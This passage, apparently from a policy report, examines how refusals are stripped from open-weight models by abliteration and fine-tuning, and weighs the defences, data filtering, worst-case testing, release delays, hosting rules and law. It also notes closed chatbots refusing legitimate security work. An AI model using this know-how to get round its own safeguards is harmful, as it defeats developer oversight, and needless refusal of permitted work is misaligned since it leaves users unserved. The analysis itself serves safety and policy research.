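The paper calls this the first method to withstand the tests its researchers used. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) chose not to use it in *Deep Ignorance* because it was expensive and delicate. They cite earlier tests in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

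Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested several such defences against abliteration, which they weren't designed to stop. SEAM, one of these defences, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. The researchers also built a defence of their own that simulates abliteration during training. The table shows how often attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got harmful answers:

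| Defence | Fine-tuning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| Tamper-resistant training | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| Abliteration-resistant training | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| Both kinds of resistant training | 43.0% | 67.0% |

Abliteration succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against the fine-tuning defences. Each kind of resistant training helped most against the attack it simulated, and training against abliteration did nothing to stop fine-tuning. Combining the two kinds of training still left attackers with a good chance of success.

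The abliteration figures are high partly because Kuo and colleagues made up to 96 edited versions of each model and counted a success if any version answered the request harmfully. When they used another judge on the same type of requests, SEAM allowed harmful answers to 73% of requests by this count, but only 58% with a single well-chosen version and 4% with a version picked at random. The higher figure matters for serious misuse because a determined attacker can try many versions, but someone who downloads one finished model gets only what that version will answer.

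The results also depend on the choice of judge. With the other judge, tamper-resistant training allowed between 26% and 62% of requests across three sets, although the paper elsewhere gives 77% for what seems to be one of the same tests. The method therefore gives some protection, but how much is unclear. Differences in scoring probably also explain part of the gap between these results and the 10.4% Yu and colleagues reported for a similar idea.

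Tamper-resistant training also lowered the Llama model's MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4, the kind of damage that people who talk about lobotomies have in mind. Abliterating the damaged model raised the score by only one point. This suggests that the refusal mechanism wasn't suppressing the missing knowledge, though the evidence is weak because the edit left the model's safeguards largely in place.

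### Whether newer models are harder to edit

Young's November 2026 comparison found that newer models did not generally resist editing more than older ones. They should if developers were getting better at protecting refusals. Young edited every model with at least three methods based on refusal directions and with one newer method that doesn't use them. For each model and method, a program tried 100 versions of the edit and kept the one that left the fewest refusals without too much change to the first word of replies to harmless prompts.

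Of the 972 harmful prompts in the test, 772 came from public test sets, and 200 were requests for malicious code that Young had helped compile. WildGuard, a model that classifies chatbot replies, decided which answers were refusals. The table shows how many percentage points more of the prompts the newer model refused than the older one:

| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based edits, average | After the newer method |
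|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small, 2024 and 2025 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Some of the increases have little to do with resistance. The newer Qwen models already refused more than the older ones before anyone edited them, and the difference was about the same afterwards.

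Many of the differences could be due to chance, because the search for a good edit is partly random. When Young repeated the search on the smallest pair, refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2, and the 14-point increase under the newer method disappeared. Given this much variation, the only clear increase is OLMo's after direction-based edits. After one of these edits, the older OLMo model refused 3.6% of the prompts and the newer one refused 65.0%.

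More varied refusals might explain the OLMo result, since researchers have seen that effect in a small OLMo model, but Young didn't test this. The newer OLMo model still wasn't hard to uncensor by other means. The method without directions left it refusing 10.8% of the prompts, slightly fewer than its predecessor, and an uncensored version that had already been published refused 0.7%.

That published model is one of eight that Young tested for comparison. Four of them refused less than Young's best edit of the same original, and their average scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and programming stayed within one point of the original's. The refusals that remained in Young's own models are therefore due more to the limits of a 100-try search than to the strength of the safeguards.

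Removing more refusals can still make a model less capable. An extra edit of Gemma 4, adapted to the model's design, left the refusal rate about 20 percentage points lower than the standard version of the same method did. But it also lowered the model's average score by 21 points, and its score on one programming test by 53. The limit on changes to the first word didn't prevent this, so a tool that relies on such a limit could produce a badly damaged model without warning its user.

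No person checked WildGuard's judgments of the edited models. The Allen Institute for AI makes both WildGuard and OLMo, and OLMo's training data include prompts from the dataset used to train WildGuard. A second judge still found an increase of 32.3 points for OLMo, nearly as large as the one WildGuard found. Each model answered each prompt once with its reasoning switched off, and might behave differently when it reasons first. The study didn't cover fine-tuning, which could remove refusals that survive a direct edit.

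### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues took a different approach and trained models on data that left out most of the dangerous material. Removing a model's refusals achieves much less if the model hasn't learned how to do what it is asked.

The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For the filtered models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. A program searched every document for terms from a list that another language model had drawn up from 24,453 biology documents. About 92% passed, and the stricter filter removed the rest. In the last phase of training, a less strict version sent the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. This cut the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for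 training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with questions about related but fairly harmless biology. They discarded many because a model could guess the answers. Choosing the longest of four options was right 46% of the time. On the questions they kept, the filtered models scored no better than chance when they had to assess each possible answer separately. The researchers found no loss on tests of other academic subjects, common sense or reading comprehension. But the filters also removed a lot of harmless text, which could have effects that standard tests miss.

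The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier defences added after pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

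Ten thousand steps is not a high barrier for a serious attacker. Each run took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would cost little. They think finding good training text would be harder. The biology documents and test questions they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

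Giving a filtered model the missing text in the prompt is much easier. The researchers used a language model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no defence or combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

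O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right text with a search engine may not need the model. That is true for simple facts, but a beginner might still want a model to explain a difficult paper or combine several. The gap also matters more as models increasingly search the web themselves.

Replacing the missing knowledge with falsehoods didn't help. Training some models on deliberately incorrect biology often raised their scores on the threat questions. The researchers suspect the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

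All of these models were small, and none could compete with the leading open models of their size. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remains in its training data, and nobody has yet publicly tested the method at that scale. Several large developers say they filter harmful text from their training data, but they don't give enough detail for outsiders to judge how well the filtering works.

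### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Filtering doesn't protect against every kind of harm. Earlier studies removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best on precise knowledge that appears in only a small share of documents. A model can't easily guess an obscure fact about a virus, but it can be insulting or try to help with a harmful request without specialised training data.

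O'Brien and colleagues didn't test hacking, but their explanation suggests it would be a poor candidate for filtering. Finding a security flaw, like finding an ordinary bug, requires understanding what a program does and noticing where it could go wrong. Models learn this skill from millions of harmless programs, and developers then strengthen it with reinforcement learning on programming problems. A filter that removed the skill would make the model bad at programming, which is one of its main uses.

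A narrower filter could remove published attacks and detailed accounts of known flaws. That might have lowered GLM-5.3's scores in the tests where memorised code helped it, but a capable programming model could still find new flaws. It can also test its ideas by running the program, which can make up for some of what it hasn't read. A model can't check its ideas about biology this way without access to a laboratory.

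Biology has this problem too, because research on vaccines and outbreaks uses some of the same knowledge as research on weapons. A company that runs a closed model could give approved scientists access to a database of the filtered material. Scientists using an open-weight model could supply the papers themselves, but so could anyone else who had them.

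## What this means for releasing open weights

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, before releasing it. The ordinary version scored zero on long questions about the stages of making a biological threat because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI had trained to comply and to do well at biology scored higher than human experts. A developer who saw only the first score would badly underestimate what people could do with the weights.

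### The argument for restriction

The case for restricting releases consists of four claims and a conclusion:

1. Somebody will remove the model's refusals.
2. The edited model will keep its abilities.
3. Those abilities will add serious harm.
4. Nobody can recall the weights after release.
5. Developers and governments should therefore judge a release by what the model can do without its refusals.

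Somebody will almost certainly remove a popular model's refusals. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and on August 31 a start-up began offering a version without its built-in refusals, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「說不說」模型* (2026). However, removal is often incomplete. Many uncensored models still refuse a fifth to a third of unsafe requests, and researchers have found ways to make refusals more durable. These obstacles may stop someone who downloads a single mediocre edit, but they do little to stop a determined person who tries several, and anyone can copy a good edit once it exists.

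The edited model usually keeps its abilities too. OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model did about as well as before on graduate-level science questions. Careless edits can do damage, and one made the Yi model worse at mathematics, but people can test for that and choose a different edit. A better objection is that developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so an edited model has less of it. Developers can show that this worked by testing the model with its refusals removed.

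The claim about serious harm is the most doubtful, and it is probably false for most open-weight models, including the small ones hobbyists usually modify. No one has publicly attributed a serious attack even to GLM-5.3. Three days after Z.ai announced the model, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with similar hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape." OpenAI sells competing closed models, so it has an interest in that view. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which quotes Brockman, suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 had done poorly at building exploits. GLM-5.3 then did much better, so a reassuring result for one model may not hold for the next.

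A restriction would also have drawbacks. People would lose the privacy and reliability of a model they run themselves, and researchers would lose the chance to study its internals. AISI notes that some work by its own Model Transparency team requires access to weights. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate an attack on its systems, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). Axios reports that Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, though Z.ai could have found them without publishing any weights. Some of the benefits also don't depend on the newest model being open, since a hospital that wants privacy may do well enough with last year's model.

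Nobody can recall released weights, but the harm they do may fade. An old model is less useful for hacking once people have fixed the flaws it can exploit and defenders have better models. Biology is different, because a dangerous method doesn't stop working when a newer model comes out.

Releases from other countries are a stronger objection. If one developer holds back a model and a foreign competitor soon releases another that is just as capable, the restriction only delays the harm:

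harm prevented = added harm per month × months until an equivalent model appears

If an equivalent model appears five months later, holding back prevents five months of harm, plus whatever later harm defenders avoid by using the time to fix their systems. That could be well worth having, but the protection is temporary, and the developer's country loses influence over which models people build on. The objection that someone else will release a similar model anyway is weaker if several countries hold back at once. It also becomes partly self-fulfilling if every developer releases a model because it expects the others to.

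Some people object because of who would control powerful models, a question that has little to do with the size of the risk and that no safety test can settle. Weidmann fears that unrestricted AI available only to the powerful will keep them in power. Z.ai makes a commercial version of this argument, saying that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software should have advanced defensive tools rather than depend on a few companies with closed models. This worry became more concrete in 2026, when the US government helped decide who regained access to Mythos 5.

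In *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, 何 (2026) reports that Andrew Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, wants researchers to look for a middle way between models that developers fully control and models with almost no limits, so that people could customise a model without removing every safeguard. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the risks of models without safeguards outweigh the benefits, because nobody controls them after release. Arditi's idea seems feasible for users who are willing to keep some limits. Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 removed DeepSeek's political censorship while making harmful answers rarer, and the start-up's version of GLM-5.3 still won't write sexual material about children or text about self-harm. But anyone with the weights can remove those limits too.

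Even people who oppose restricting open weights have reason to accept the conclusion about testing, because it follows from the well-supported claims that refusals will disappear and abilities will remain. Whether to hold a model back is a separate question that depends on how much harm its release would add and what people would lose without it.

### Testing as if the safeguards were gone

Wallace and colleagues call OpenAI's method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with expertise in reinforcement learning and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch. They played this attacker by removing the model's refusals and then trying to make it as good as possible at biology or hacking.

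For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web and gave it several sets of biology questions. It also had its o3 model insert errors into laboratory instructions, and trained gpt-oss to find them. It compared the retrained gpt-oss with a version of o3 that rarely refused, as a stand-in for what an attacker could get from a closed model. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web access. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions.

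For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a practice system. The training made almost no difference. Scores on a separate set of professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and the model never completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general problems, such as wasting time or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

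Retrying would help an attacker somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but hundreds of failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model's capability is "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. In biology, this means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached this level in either field, even after the malicious fine-tuning, and the company released the original model. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to release.

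OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, and it chose the attacker, the threshold and most of the tests. Still, this was a much harder test than counting refusals. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss for malicious use but not the other open-weight models, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

The hacking result may understate what further training can do. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, using longer and more varied training tasks, and GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high at building exploits. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data were fairly small and included no newly discovered real-world flaws. A state or large criminal group with better data might get much more hacking ability from an open-weight model than OpenAI's test suggested. The test could also miss knowledge that an attacker restores through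 further pretraining.

Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each release only by its marginal risk. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 80 points on a test, the best open-weight model scores 50, and developers accept any release that adds no more than 5 points. After six such releases, an open-weight model could score 80. Developers therefore need an absolute limit as well as a comparison with existing models.

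### Z.ai's two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it said it would withhold the weights for about two weeks while it completed security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that selected partners would get access first and that only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, said this was, to Wagner's knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

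Z.ai described three safeguards: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor what the model does, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so people who download the model can run it without the rest, including the limits on unverified users, and then edit the weights to undo the training. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

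The tests by Anthropic and Irregular showed that the safety training was weak. But two more weeks of it could hardly have changed the long-term result, because the start-up's version without refusals appeared 17 days after the announcement.

A delay can still help if defenders use the model first. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and attackers could no longer use GLM-5.3 to exploit any flaw that its partners fixed before the release. But two weeks is a short time to find flaws, write fixes and get people to install them. Z.ai also announced the approximate release date before it had finished the assessments. A delay protects people more if the developer says in advance which results would extend it or cancel the release.

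The hold didn't cover the smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released its weights while those of the main model were still due. Flash has 320 billion parameters, and the main model has 753 billion. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, the main model would take up about 377 gigabytes, so few individuals could run it at home.

### Rules at Hugging Face

Websites that host models can't delete copies people have already downloaded, but they can make new copies harder to find. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. A model with its refusals removed wasn't necessarily designed for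 any of the prohibited purposes, so it's unclear whether the policy allows most of these models.

In early October Hugging Face removed an abliterated version of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated it was for offensive cyber operations. Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same account stayed on the site, where users could download it after accepting conditions. Its maker claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other accounts continued to offer models for offensive hacking, including one whose makers said they had tested its ability to write working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and not the others.

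If Hugging Face judges a model mainly by how it is advertised, an uploader can get around the rule by renaming it. The models that remain may be just as capable as the one the company removed. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes an earlier example of uneven moderation, in which the site took down models that imitated the Chinese president singing but still hosted similar ones of Joe Biden.

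The computer security expert Alan Woodward makes the best case for stricter hosting rules. He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from offering the resulting models to everyone. Many people who would download a finished model might not bother to make one. Stricter rules would do least to stop skilled groups, which are also the most able to run a large model.

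Bans can also move models from one site to another. Payment companies pressured Civitai, another site for sharing AI models, into banning models that imitate real people. People had used many of these models to make sexual images without consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face is hosting 5,000 nonconsensual AI models of real people* describes how users organised on Discord to save copies and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Weidmann is already preparing for a similar ban on abliterated models. Moving them elsewhere might still reduce casual use, since they would be harder to find through programs and search results.

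Hugging Face might do better to restrict only edited versions of the few models that are highly capable at hacking or biology, whatever those versions are called, than to ban every uncensored model. Small role-play models could stay unrestricted. This would require reliable tests of the original models, which CAISI and AISI already provide for some of them.

Any such decision may soon be up to Nvidia, which makes the chips that run most large AI models. On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In July, it had signed an open letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership," along with more than 200 other companies and organisations. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) says the purchase puts the company at the centre of the open-source movement. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep open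 models popular, since people need chips to run them. But it also needs government approval for some exports, so it may be more sensitive to political pressure than Hugging Face was. A single unexplained removal is too little evidence to predict Nvidia's policy.

### European law

The EU's AI Act places most of the responsibility on the original developer. It regulates general-purpose models, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) identify mainly by the amount of computation used in training. A model that generates text usually qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause serious harm across the EU.

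Developers of open models are partly exempt. They don't have to keep technical documents for the authorities, write documentation for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and share the model for free. A licence that allows only non-commercial use doesn't qualify, but a licence may include reasonable safety restrictions on particular uses.

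A model with systemic risk loses the exemption, even if it is completely open. Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model against attack, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Most models that people uncensor are probably too small for this. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs

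6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

This is enough for the model to count as general-purpose, but only about a fourteenth of the threshold for systemic risk. The developer's remaining duties for such an open model do not concern refusals.

Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change significantly alters its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the guidelines ask whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Abliteration comes nowhere near that. Suppose the original has 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, so that a third of its training comes to 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If an automated tool processes 100 million tokens while looking for a good edit, it uses

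2 × 70 billion × 100 million = 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

The threshold is about 150,000 times higher. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists this as a disadvantage of compute thresholds in general, because they miss changes that increase risk but use little compute, such as a little fine-tuning to remove safeguards.

The compute threshold therefore excludes abliteration, but it is only an indicator. The underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk, and removing the refusals from a very capable model might qualify. The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes this seem unlikely, since it says people who modify a model become providers only in exceptional cases and mentions only the compute threshold. Neither document is legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would have the final say.

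In explaining the threshold, the Commission's guidelines also state its belief that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how modifications above it will change a model's systemic risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of much smaller changes, and removing refusals is about as foreseeable as any. On that reading, the developer of an open model with systemic risk would have to assess it as if the refusals were already gone, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This duty makes sense because only the original developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

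On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can also require a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but this wouldn't affect copies people already have. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to comply.

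A separate ban took effect on December 2, 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that it covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual material about real people without their consent. The ban applies based on what a system produces rather than how much computation somebody used to modify it, so an edit that takes little computation offers no obvious way around it.

### American and Chinese rules

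US state laws also focus on large developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require them to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They must report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, where the duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law that will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

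These laws could make a large company explain publicly why it considers an open release safe. They do little about the people who edit models, whose revenue is far below the New York threshold. Incident reports also work less well for open weights, because a developer can't report misuse that it never sees.

The federal government has done little to regulate open models. In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework under which major developers would have new models checked for safety before release, but it doesn't cover open-source models, 商傳媒 reports. No federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations criticised the sale of the refusal-free GLM-5.3, saying American companies were selling dangerous capabilities without any oversight. According to Axios, the administration appears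 to be considering ways to regulate open models.

China may do more to limit future releases. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The rules might therefore slow the next GLM model without affecting copies of GLM-5.3. If China did restrict its most capable models, American developers would find it harder to argue that holding back their own would achieve nothing.

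### Reducing the demand

Companies with closed chatbots could also give people fewer reasons to look for an uncensored model. The start-up selling the edited GLM-5.3 seems to be targeting developers who find the safeguards on models such as Fable 5 too cautious. Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model during the attack because a commercial one refused to help. Both sets of customers might have stayed with a closed model that refused legitimate security work less often.

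Reducing needless refusals would probably most help people who use a chatbot for ordinary work and are only occasionally refused. They already have an account and a capable model, so they have little reason to install a weaker one. Vetted access could do the same for security professionals and biologists. But it works less well in an emergency unless they applied beforehand, and it doesn't address Hugging Face's wish to keep stolen credentials off another company's servers. It would also leave out many students and hobbyists.

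An adult mode, which would allow sexual content for users who have proved they are adults, might reach more people. Many customers of erotic role-play websites already pay a company and send it their conversations, so they might accept a similar service from a larger company with better models. But people who run a model at home to keep their fantasies private may not want to prove their age to OpenAI. Replika's users also have reason to worry that a company could remove the feature later. No major company is likely to allow every kind of legal fiction, especially fiction about sexual violence.

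Nobody has measured how much of the market these changes would win back. Weidmann says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, but that is hard to check, and as the maker of a removal tool he has an interest in saying so. Only 16% of the GitHub projects that 10a Labs counted were security tools. That figure covers projects, not users, but it suggests vetted access for security workers would leave most of the demand in place.

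A smaller market for uncensored models also wouldn't mean less crime. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 50 want answers to legal requests that chatbots refuse, 40 want privacy or control, and 10 are criminals. If 30 of the first 50 return to chatbots because they have improved, the market shrinks by 30%, but all 10 criminals remain, and their share rises from 10% to about 14%. Still, a host such as Hugging Face could then restrict the most dangerous edits with less harm to legitimate users.

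These measures would miss many people who have done nothing wrong. A therapist may need to keep patients' words on a private machine, and a programmer may want a model that never changes. A more permissive ChatGPT wouldn't satisfy Eric Hartford either, because OpenAI would still decide what it answers.
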